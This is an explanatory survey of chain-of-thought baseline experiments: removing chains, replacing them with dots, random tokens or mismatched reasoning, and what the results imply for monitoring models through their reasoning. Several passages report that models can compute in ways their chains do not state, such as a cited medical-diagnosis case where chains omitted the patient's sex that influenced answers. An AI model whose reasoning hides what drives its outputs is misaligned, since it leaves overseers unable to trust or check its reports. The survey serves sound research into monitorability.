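# Reasoning-free and random-token baselines in chain-of-thought experiments

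## What the baselines are and what they test

A large language model is a program that reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and continues it one token at a time. A chain of thought, or chain, is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". They put eight worked solutions before each question, and large models then wrote their own solutions. This more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Developers have since trained models to write chains by default.

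A model that answers correctly after a sensible chain of thought might have given the same answer from the question alone. To test this, experimenters keep the question, remove the chain or replace it with something meaningless, and collect the answer again. The score under such a control is the floor, and experimenters attribute the difference between the floor and the normal score to the reasoning.

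Safety researchers care about the result because they hope to catch misbehaving models by reading their chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice a "fragile opportunity". If a model would have acted the same way without its chain of thought, a harmless-looking chain is poor evidence that the action is harmless.

### From question and chain to answer

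In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) write P(a | q, r) for the probability that a model gives answer a after question q and reasoning chain r. To test whether the chain matters, an experimenter replaces r with an altered text r′, keeps q the same, and compares P(a | q, r′) with P(a | q, r).

The chain can matter because of how a model runs. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function that takes the whole text so far and returns one token, which the program appends to the text before calling the function again. Only the tokens pass from one call to the next, since the model could recompute everything else from them. The paper compares this to a person solving a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word in each interval. That person would need to write down intermediate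 results.

A model may need its chain because it cannot reach the answer in a single forward pass. The chain may instead have no effect because the question alone settles the answer, or it may help only by giving the model more positions at which to compute, regardless of the wording. The task makes a large difference. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered a number or an operator in one step of a correct chain, cut the chain there, and had Gemma-2-9B continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, but in 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, a more difficult collection. Because the model could reason further after the altered step, a recovered answer on GSM8K shows only that this step did not fix the outcome. The model may still have needed a chain.

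### Information, dependence and faithfulness

People who say that a model "uses" its chain of thought may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A chain contains information about the answer if someone who knows the question can predict the answer better after reading the chain. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure this as the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X), where X is the prompt, Z the chain and O the output. It is the average of log P(O | Z, X) − log P(O | X). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that a chain with no information beyond the prompt, for which this value is zero, cannot help in monitoring. But Anwar and colleagues point out that the value is also positive for a justification written after the fact and for a chain that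 merely contains part of the output. Researchers studying explanations had already encountered this problem, which they called label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) addresses it by separating explanations that give the answer away on their own from those that do not, measuring how much each group helps a reader who also has the input, and averaging the two results.

The answer depends on the chain if changing the chain, with the question held fixed, changes the answer or its probability. This is a claim about an intervention, so the mutual information between chain and answer can neither establish it nor rule it out. A model might write a chain that states an answer it could have given immediately. The chain then predicts the answer perfectly, but deleting it does no harm. A model might also write the same chain every time it sees a given question. Then I(O; Z | X) is zero,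 because the question already determines the chain, but deleting the chain might still make the answer wrong.

Faithfulness is a stricter requirement. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which says that a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since hardly any explanation would pass an all-or-nothing test.

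An answer can depend on a chain that is not faithful. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but adds ten to every number it writes and subtracts ten whenever it reads one, so its record is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Changing an entry changes the result, but anyone who takes the record at face value will misunderstand the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a less artificial example. It examines medical diagnoses that a model gave with a probability below 1% when it had no chain, so the chain was clearly needed. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in this group, and the chains almost never mentioned this.

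A chain can also be faithful, at least in principle, when the answer does not depend on it. Lanham and colleagues accept that a chain written after the model has settled on its answer could still correctly describe how the model got there. They also acknowledge that they cannot independently observe the model's internal process, so they have no ground truth to check any chain against. Deleting or replacing text therefore tests only dependence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, recommend that authors state which links between computation, chain and an overseer's verdict they tested and which they assumed.

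The measured dependence of an answer on its reasoning steps also varies with the intervention. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B synthetic lookup problems and swapped one intermediate result for another. The answer changed to the one the swap implied in 88.2% of cases when they edited the text, and in 76.9% when they left the text unchanged and swapped the model's internal activations at that step. Part of the effect of editing the text may come from the model rereading a transcript that has become inconsistent.

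### The controls, applied to one chain

This example pairs a question from Lanham and colleagues' addition tests, "What is 264 + 964?", with a made-up chain of three lines. Slashes mark the line breaks.

| Control | Text between question and answer | What remains of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact chain) | Split 964 into 900 and 64. / 264 plus 900 is 1164. / 1164 plus 64 is 1228. | Everything |
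| Removal | (nothing) | Nothing |
| Dots | ... ... ... ... ... ... ... ... | At most its length |
| Random tokens | velt ); Ost krit _id ancy umber tein però | At most its length |
| Random words | 64 plus 900 is 1164 into 64 plus 1228 264 is 900 and plus 1164 964 | Its vocabulary, here with the answer |
| Irrelevant reasoning | The month of March has 31 days. / 31 minus 12 is 19. / So 19 days remain. | Its style and length |
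| Shuffled lines | 1164 plus 64 is 1228. / Split 964 into 900 and 64. / 264 plus 900 is 1164. | Everything except the order of the steps |
| Shuffled words | is 64 1164 900 Split plus 1228 into 264 is 64 964 plus 1164 and 900 | Every word, in no order |

The reasoning-free baseline removes the chain of thought. Chen and colleagues leave the chain out of the prompt, while Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, add an instruction not to think. In both cases, the experimenter has to decide what the model may write next. In free generation, the model may write anything, including a new chain, so the score reflects how well it solves the problem afresh. In answer-only mode, the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply (called prefilling), such as "Thus, the answer is", and the model can only complete the sentence.

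Filler tokens are fixed, meaningless text that takes the place of the chain of thought. Dots are the oldest kind. Wei and colleagues prompted the model to write the dots itself, while Lanham and colleagues inserted them. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler, including counting, digits of pi and lists of animals, and kept each sequence the same for every question.

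For the random-token baseline, Chen and colleagues replace each token of the chain with one drawn uniformly at random. For the random-word baseline, they draw each word from the chain itself, with probability proportional to how often it occurs there, so the random words the model sees can include the answer. The chain in the table has sixteen words, one of which is the answer, 1228. Sixteen draws will include 1228 at least once with probability 1 − (15/16)^16, or about 64%.

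The irrelevant-reasoning control replaces the model's reasoning with reasoning about a different subject. Liu and colleagues, for example, might replace reasoning about a string of binary digits with a calendar-date calculation of the same token length. Shuffling, unlike these other baselines, tests whether the order of the content matters. Because it keeps the content, it cannot serve as a floor, and Chen and colleagues compare their shuffled chains with removal and random tokens as lower bounds. Those lower bounds often give different results on the same data, and the right choice among them depends on the claim being tested.

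### What accuracy under meaningless text can mean

If an experimenter picks the text r′ without regard to the question q or its correct answer a*, then r′ is statistically independent of both, and I(a*; r′ | q) = 0. This means r′ adds no information about the correct answer beyond what q already provides, whatever the model does with the text.

Accuracy above zero must then come from somewhere else. The model may work out or recall the answer from the question, or it may guess, which succeeds a quarter of the time with four options. The additional tokens may give it room to compute. The format may also act as a cue, for instance by steering the model toward the short reply that the grader expects. Baherwani and colleagues accept that their filler might work as such a cue. They also found that it could do harm, because some word lists pushed one model out of its concise answer format.

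It is easy to choose filler that isn't independent of the problem. Random words drawn from the chain are not independent, as the sum above shows. Replacing a chain token by token also preserves its length, which may indicate how hard the problem is. Wei and colleagues matched the number of dots to the number of characters in the equation that solves the problem, so the number of dots gave a little information about the solution. Using the same filler sequence for every problem avoids this.

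### How extra tokens add computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every position in the text through the same fixed stack of layers. At each layer, a position can use what the layer below computed at earlier positions, through an operation called attention. If the model must answer at once, the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can take. A dot adds another position, with its own internal values at each layer. The dot means nothing, but those values can hold results the model computed from the question, and the position that produces the answer can use them.

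Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, explain this with 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three tuples in a list of number tuples add up to zero in every coordinate, modulo 10. The model can use each dot to process one pair of tuples. One layer adds the pair, and the next searches the list for a third tuple that completes the sum. The final position then checks whether the search succeeded at any dot. The model processes all the pairs in parallel.

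Dots cannot provide a longer sequence of steps. When a model writes 1164 in a chain, that token enters the first layer on the next forward pass, so the model can use all its layers to build on it. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) contrasts the "wider" parallel computation that filler allows with the deeper sequential computation of a chain.

Complexity theory makes the difference between blank tokens and chains of thought precise. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that slightly idealized transformers with a polynomial number of blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates may take majority votes. The proof uses n^k blank tokens as storage for a logical formula with k variables over an input of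 length n, with one token for each assignment of the variables. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain of polynomial length lets a transformer solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) adds that a chain of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine. With a chain of polynomial length, a transformer can therefore decide whether two points in a network are connected, but under standard conjectures it cannot do so with any polynomial number of blank tokens.

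These theorems show that a transformer with suitable weights could do this, but not that a trained model does. A gain from filler does not prove hidden calculation, because inserted tokens also shift positions and redistribute attention, as Baherwani and colleagues note. In one of their multiplication tests, the gain persisted even after they prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, so it cannot have come from work on the question at those positions.

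### Scoring the result

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most common measure. It can stay level while many individual answers change, if gains and losses cancel out, so Lanham and colleagues also record agreement, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer as with its full chain, right or wrong. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only about one point, from 42% to 43%, but cutting it short changed the model's answers more than on any of the other seven tasks except one.

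Both measures miss changes too small to alter the answer. If the probability of an answer falls from 0.99 to 0.60 when the chain disappears, the model will usually still give it. The log-probability, log P(a | q, r), registers the fall. Liu and colleagues turn it into a score between −1 and 1:

(log p_orig − log p_control) / −(log p_orig + log p_control)

Here p_orig is the probability of the model's original answer after the intact chain, and p_control is its probability under the control. They call the score Necessity when the control is removal and Substantivity when it is irrelevant reasoning. A value near zero means the control made little difference. The score is very sensitive to p_orig. A fall from 0.99 to 0.60 gives 0.96, close to the maximum, whereas a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 gives only 0.40, even though it halves the probability.

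## Replacing the reasoning with dots: the experiments of 2022 and 2023

The dots control dates from the start of chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues wanted to know why their worked solutions raised accuracy. One possible explanation was that a chain allows extra computation, especially on harder problems, where chains are longer. To isolate this effect, they had the model write only dots before its answer, one for each character of the equation that solves the problem.

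They also ran two other controls. In the first, the model wrote the equation and then the answer, to test whether a chain helps only by setting up a calculation. In the second, the model gave its answer before its reasoning. The worked examples in the prompt still contained reasoning, which might have helped the model draw on relevant knowledge, but the answer could not depend on reasoning the model had not yet written.

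Most of the results come from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because queries to GPT-3 and PaLM were limited and expensive. SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS are also sets of math word problems. The last two tasks are joining the final letters of two words and tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

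| What LaMDA wrote | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Chain, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

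LaMDA's accuracy with dots was within two points of its answer-only accuracy on all six tasks. Differences of that size are not much larger than the variation Wei and colleagues saw when they reordered the examples in the prompt. They concluded that additional computation did not by itself explain the success of chains of thought. However, dots lowered PaLM's accuracy on SayCan, a set of 120 requests to a robot, from 80.8% to 74.2%, or by about eight requests, while a chain of thought raised it to 91.7%.

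Writing only the equation improved accuracy by 5.8 points on ASDiv, where a full chain improved it by 6.5, but it brought no improvement on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one step. In their example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20, for a total of 9. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". The equation wrongly takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, but 4 + 20 * 0.25 happens to equal 9, so the final mistake was in the arithmetic. The example therefore doesn't show whether the chain helped with the translation or the arithmetic.

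The dots control also had a weakness, because it gave the model fewer token positions than a chain would. In the paper's best-known example, the equation 5 + 6 = 11 has ten characters, counting spaces, and so becomes ten dots, while the chain has 21 words, numbers and symbols. Ten dots provide at most half as many positions as the chain, and fewer if the model's vocabulary has single tokens for runs of dots. A model that needed as many positions as a chain provides would therefore have failed this test.

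### Eight tasks, with and without a chain

A year later, Lanham and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, extended the experiment to more tasks and varied the number of dots up to the length of the longest chain. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected reasoning to help. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter assistant, first trained to predict text and then tuned on human judgments of its replies.

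For each question, they started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step:" and let it write a chain. They then asked for the most likely answer in answer-only mode and read it from the model's probabilities for the option letters. They collected 100 chains per question, sampling at random so that the chains differed. The chains were short by current standards, averaging four sentences, and 89% had three to six.

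| Task | Questions | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) | Area over the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28 | 43 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | Logic, from China's civil service exam | 42 | 43 | 0.26 |
| MMLU | Exam questions on 57 subjects | 68 | 71 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag | Picking the right continuation of a text | 71 | 66 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 59 | 63 | 0.11 |
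| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82 | 84 | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge | Grade-school science, harder set | 88 | 90 | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science, easier set | 96 | 96 | 0.02 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the chain of thought was of little use on most of these tasks. It raised accuracy by 15.3 points on AQuA and by 0.8 to 4.4 points on six other tasks, and lowered it by 4.7 points on HellaSwag.

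### Cutting the chain back

The last column of the table comes from a test called early answering. Lanham and colleagues cut each finished chain short after every sentence, down to no text at all. After each cut they asked the model for the answer again and checked whether it matched the answer after the complete chain. They wanted to find what they call post-hoc reasoning, which the model produces when its conclusion is already fixed.

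The curve plots the share of matching answers against the share of the chain that remains, and it ends at 100%, where the chain is complete. The area over the curve is the area between it and a flat line at 100%. This area is zero if no cut changes an answer, and it grows as cuts change more answers.

As a made-up example, suppose that a set of four-sentence chains gives 40% matching answers with no sentences left, 50% with one, 50% with two, 70% with three and 100% with all four. The mismatches are then 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Joining the points with straight lines, the area is

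0.25 × (0.55 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.15) = 0.40,

where each number in the brackets is the average mismatch over one quarter of the chain. Lanham and colleagues computed an area for each chain length and averaged these areas for each task, giving common lengths more weight.

The real scores ran from 0.44 on AQuA to 0.02 on ARC Easy. The full chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. AQuA's curve also stayed low until the last two sentences, so the model rarely reached its final answer from only the early part of a chain. Some of the late rise may be because the chains almost always stated the answer near the end.

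In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, which is 7.2% of the population. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, so the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The area over the curve ranged from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy, and the ranking of tasks was nearly the same as in the first test.

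Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the effect of removing the chain depended on model size, comparing answers with the full chain to answers with none across a series of similar models. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They then used addition problems, varying the difficulty by adding 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models kept the same answer more often, and so did models of any given size on easier sums. The natural explanation is that a model needs the chain less when it can already do the problem. Lanham and colleagues described the larger models' reasoning as less faithful, but later critics disputed this interpretation.

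### LogiQA: strong dependence without a gain

LogiQA is the clearest case of gains and losses canceling out. The chain raised accuracy about as little on LogiQA as on ARC Easy, yet the area over the curve is 0.26 for LogiQA and 0.02 for ARC Easy.

If a model gets 42 of 100 questions right without a chain and 43 with one, it may have changed as few as one answer or as many as all 100. It would change all 100 if it missed the 42 it had got right, corrected 43 of the 58 it had got wrong, and chose different wrong options for the other 15. Conversely, MMLU and HellaSwag both have an area of 0.12, but the chain helped on one and hurt on the other.

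Lanham and colleagues offer two reasons why the model might have depended on its chains for LogiQA and AQuA. It did poorly on both tasks without a chain, so it may have had little else to base its answers on. Both tasks also involve logical reasoning, where it is clearer which answer follows from a given argument. The comparison of model sizes favors the first reason, because dependence varied with model size on the same task.

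Another possibility is that a model unsure of its answer changes it after reading almost any text, including a poor argument. Early answering can't rule this out, because it compares a chain only with shorter versions of itself. Meaningless text of the same length would be a better comparison, if the experimenter records how often it changes the answer.

### Dots up to the length of the longest chain

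Lanham and colleagues did try meaningless text, but for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether the model used a chain's token positions for helpful work that the chain did not mention. If so, an equal number of meaningless tokens should also improve its performance.

Lanham and colleagues kept the question and the final request for an answer but replaced the chain of thought with dots. Each unit of filler was a space followed by three periods and counted as one token. For every question, they started with no filler and added five tokens at a time, up to the length of the longest of the 100 chains for that question. They plotted accuracy against percentiles of the real chain lengths for the task, so the 50th percentile means as many filler tokens as there are tokens in a chain of median length. In their illustration, the question is what 5! equals, and the model answers 120 after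 its chain but 100 after three lines of dots.

Strings of dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks. Some of the strings were as long as the longest chains, which removes the doubt about length in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. The result matters most for AQuA, the only task on which chains produced a large gain (15 points). On ARC Easy, a chain added less than one point, so there was almost no gain for extra computation to explain.

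On some tasks, including TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy fell slightly as the strings of dots grew longer. Lanham and colleagues suggest that long runs of dots may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If so, the dots both remove the reasoning and put the model in an unfamiliar situation, which makes the score with dots too low to use as a baseline. Subtracting it from the score with a chain of thought would overstate the chain's benefit, because the difference would include the harm done by the dots. Removing the chain without replacing it avoids this particular problem.

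The same unfamiliarity limits what the null result can establish. This model got no benefit from dots, so additional positions were not enough to produce the gain. But a model that can't make use of strange text might still do unstated work while it writes ordinary sentences, which it has learned to process, so the result does not show that everything the model computed during a real chain appeared in the text.

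Lanham and colleagues also scored this test by accuracy alone, so for LogiQA they left out the most useful number, how often dots changed the model's answer. If dots had changed it about as often as removing the chain did, that would have suggested the model was unsure. If the answers after dots had matched the answers without a chain, there would have been a stronger case that the model was using the content of its reasoning.

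A chain might also help through information the model hides in its choice of words or punctuation, rather than through its apparent meaning. To test this, Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the chains without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks. From this and the result with dots, they concluded that neither extra computation nor information hidden in the phrasing was driving the gains.

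### Counting and the alphabet

Lanham's early results prompted a small study at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and mixed results for GPT-4.

Sachan used a different method from Anthropic's. Three examples in the prompt showed the model what to do, such as counting to ten between a question and its answer, and the model then had to write the filler itself. He considered counting, the alphabet, repeated dots, and stock openings such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that", but dropped the last two after they did poorly in early trials. His results therefore extend the null finding to other kinds of filler rather than repeating the original test.

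GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes when they had to write the filler themselves, such as skipping a number while counting to 20. A model that struggles to count may have less capacity left for the problem, which would hide a small benefit from the filler. Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by inserting the filler for the model.

Sachan tested GPT-3 on different tasks, 13 of them from BIG-Bench Hard. He measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy, and still found no benefit from filler in any size of GPT-3. He later thought these tasks were a poor choice because most need a sequence of steps, which filler cannot supply.

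Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers should suit filler better. The usual method goes step by step, but a model could use each filler position to test one possible divisor, then pick the largest that works. Sachan tested GPT-4 on this task, as well as on summing 10 to 15 numbers, continuing quadratic sequences, and solving GSM8K problems.

The results did not fit the theory. GPT-4's scores on common divisors were noisy and showed no clear trend, and filler did not help with the sequences. But accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K, whose word problems mostly have to be solved one step at a time. The gain was statistically significant and appeared again with a slightly different prompt. Sachan had no explanation for it. A commenter on the post suggested that such odd text might make GPT-4 drop habits from its assistant training that hurt its math. Sachan doubted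 this because GPT-3.5 and Claude had similar training but did not show the effect.

The gain also did not carry over to other math problems. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested GPT-4 with filler on two new problem sets. Its accuracy went from 16.6% to 16.9% on competition problems and from 10.5% to 10.3% on generated arithmetic. Neither change is meaningful. Greenblatt did not test GSM8K, so Sachan's result may be specific to that dataset or to the version of GPT-4 Sachan used. But the general finding that filler does not help no longer holds for many newer models, as shown by Greenblatt; Baherwani and colleagues; and Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) in *Reading Between the Dots*.

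## Models trained on meaningless or mismatched reasoning

The models that gained nothing from dots in 2022 and 2023 had probably never learned to use them. Pfau and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch, using a four-layer, 34-million-parameter version of Llama, a model design published by Meta. Each training example contained a problem and its answer, with a chain of thought, filler or nothing in between.

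### A problem that splits into parts

Their main task was the 3SUM problem described earlier, which is to decide whether any three tuples in a list add up to zero, modulo 10. A small instance has four tuples of two digits: A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13. The answer is yes, because the digits of B, C and D add up to 10 in both places, which is zero modulo 10.

One way to find this out is to add every pair, then look for a third tuple that cancels one of the sums. AB gives 80, AC 37, AD 28, BC 97, BD 88 and CD 35, and B's 75 cancels the 35. No sum depends on another, so a model can work out all six at the same time, each at a different dot.

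Another way is to check the triples digit by digit. Only two triples, ABC and BCD, cancel in the first digit. The second digits of ABC add up to 12, which leaves 2, and those of BCD add up to 10, which leaves 0. This method takes less writing, but the first sums must be done before anyone can tell which triples need a second. Pfau and colleagues wrote training chains of both types, pairwise and digit by digit.

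With four tuples, either method is quick. Other problems are serial whatever the method. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone rearranges the cups a hundred times. The obvious method needs the ball's position after 49 moves to find its position after 50. One can also repeatedly merge neighboring moves into single moves, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, while the model has a fixed number of layers. Under standard conjectures, no shortcut avoids this growth. Dots don't give the model more rounds, but a chain of thought does, because the model can write down the ball's position after every move.

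Pfau and colleagues describe the problems that filler helps with by their quantifier depth, the number of nested "there is" or "for every" clauses needed to state the problem. 3SUM has a depth of three, because it is stated as "there is a tuple x, a tuple y and a tuple z that sum to zero." With n tuples and k clauses, n^k dots are enough, the same number as in Merrill and Sabharwal's later proof. 3SUM needs only about n², because attention can search for the third tuple. Attention relates positions in pairs, so Pfau and colleagues expected transformers without filler to have trouble beyond a depth of two, which they supported with experiments but did not prove. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) found that exact results like Merrill and Sabharwal's still hold under many changes to the model's design, but not under changes to the model's numerical precision or depth.

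### What the dots added

On lists of six tuples, the models learned 3SUM with or without dots. As the lists grew, the models without dots became less accurate than those with them. With 12 tuples of three digits, the models with dots were right every time. Those without were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, even though they had trained for five times as many passes through the data.

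In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts how many pairs in a list add up to zero. This would be easy without the random shift that alters every digit. Only the last token of the question identifies the shift, so the model can't start matching pairs while it reads the list. The table gives accuracy in percent. The 2SUM-Transform figures are the best of five runs, which varied widely.

| Text before the answer | 3SUM, 12 tuples | 2SUM-Transform |
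|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 100 | 95.1 |
| Filler | 100 | 93.6 |
| Nothing | 66 | 78.7 |

Always giving the most common answer would score 63% on 2SUM-Transform. The filler in this task repeated the shifted numbers from the question, with a dot after each, instead of using only dots. This added no information, but it let the model process the list again after the shift had been given.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether the models computed something at the dots by freezing a trained 3SUM model and retraining only its last attention layer, with fewer dots to read from. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On one-digit tuples, which a model can solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score. The retrained layer therefore needed the dots only for the harder problems.

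Using dots as a no-reasoning baseline can hide a model's use of intermediate computation. On 3SUM, models score 34 points higher with a chain of thought than with no intervening text, but no higher than with dots, because these models can also use the dots to work out the answer. They needed the computation at those positions, but not the wording of the chain.

### How hard it is to teach

With 14 tuples, all three models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy, no better than models that answered immediately. Training on a mix of dots and digit-by-digit chains also failed in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, accuracy with dots passed 95%, but the model still reached 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it hardly used them.

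Training worked with an even mixture of dots and pairwise chains. In a pairwise chain, the training signal corrects the model at every position, which teaches it the same computations it needs to perform at the dots. With dots alone, there is no such correction because only the final answer depends on the problem. Pfau and colleagues doubted that ordinary text, where most reasoning steps depend on earlier ones, would teach this skill, but some large models have since performed better with filler without any special training.

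*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* found the same difficulty with parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Two-layer transformers did no better than guessing when trained only on the final answer. When training also included labels for intermediate results, models without filler were down to chance accuracy by 100 bits, while those with filler did well on much longer strings. The model could again compute the labels for the filler positions in parallel. They marked whether the string had at least one 1, at least two, and so on.

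Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, got better results on ordinary language by introducing meaningless tokens earlier, during pretraining. They scattered a new "pause" token through the pretraining text, where it made up a tenth of the tokens, and the model didn't have to predict it. In later training on each task, they put 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. With one billion parameters, this model beat a standard one on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 points on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD but only one point on GSM8K, from 7.5% to 8.5%. A standard model given pauses only in the later training improved less and on fewer tasks, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell. Adding periods to a standard model's input had no effect, as in the experiments by Lanham and colleagues.

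Teaching models to use filler late in training has remained unreliable. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train Qwen3-235B with various fillers. On multiplication, the model settled within about 30 steps on lists of colors, fruits and the NATO alphabet, but these lists gave it no lasting advantage over answering without filler. Training on worked examples also failed. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports more success using fixed blocks of filler as a workspace, with a training signal designed for them.

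### Search traces from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models on detailed, well-formed reasoning about a different problem than the one posed. Unlike dots, which have no content, this reasoning could mislead a model.

The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning was a record of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest sum of the number of steps needed to reach it and the estimated distance to the goal. Each entry names a cell, gives these two numbers, and shows whether the algorithm has just added the cell to its list or finished with it. A program can therefore check every step of a record, which it could not do with reasoning in ordinary English.

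Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned to give only the path, and others to write a correct record of the A* search first. For a third condition, they shuffled the records among the mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but had another maze's record. They trained one set of models on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have corridors and no loops, and another on open, cave-like mazes in the style of the earlier Searchformer project.

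The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes in which each model found a legal path to the goal. Kruskal and depth-first mazes also have corridors without loops, while Drunkard mazes are cave-like.

| Training mazes and text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, path only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct records | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
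| Wilson, swapped records | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer, correct records | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer, swapped records | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, but they did about as well as the models trained on correct records, or better. The gap was largest for the two Searchformer models on cave-like mazes, where the one trained on swapped records scored more than 30 points higher. That lead shrank to between 21 and 22 points in a second run with different starting weights, and a different shuffling of the records gave scores similar to the original ones. Of the two Wilson models, the one trained on swapped records scored 11.7 points higher on Drunkard mazes, and both failed almost completely on Searchformer mazes.

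Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the path, raised the accuracy of the Wilson model with swapped records to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, compared with 89.6% for the Wilson model with correct records. On Searchformer mazes, the Searchformer model with correct records produced more correct paths after this training, but the share of those paths that came after a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

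Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the records help for reasons unrelated to what they mean to a reader. When they swapped only some of the records in a smaller training set, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%, so consistency may matter more than correctness. A plausible reason is that training on a mixture doesn't teach a model when to rely on its record, while training only on swapped records can teach it to ignore their content.

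The rise from 10% to 83.3% on Wilson mazes still needs explaining. Search records can run to thousands of tokens, so the model has many positions at which to work on the actual maze while it writes about an imaginary one. Valmeekam and colleagues did not compare swapped records with dots of the same length, so the experiment can't separate this effect from others, such as the benefit of learning what mazes look like.

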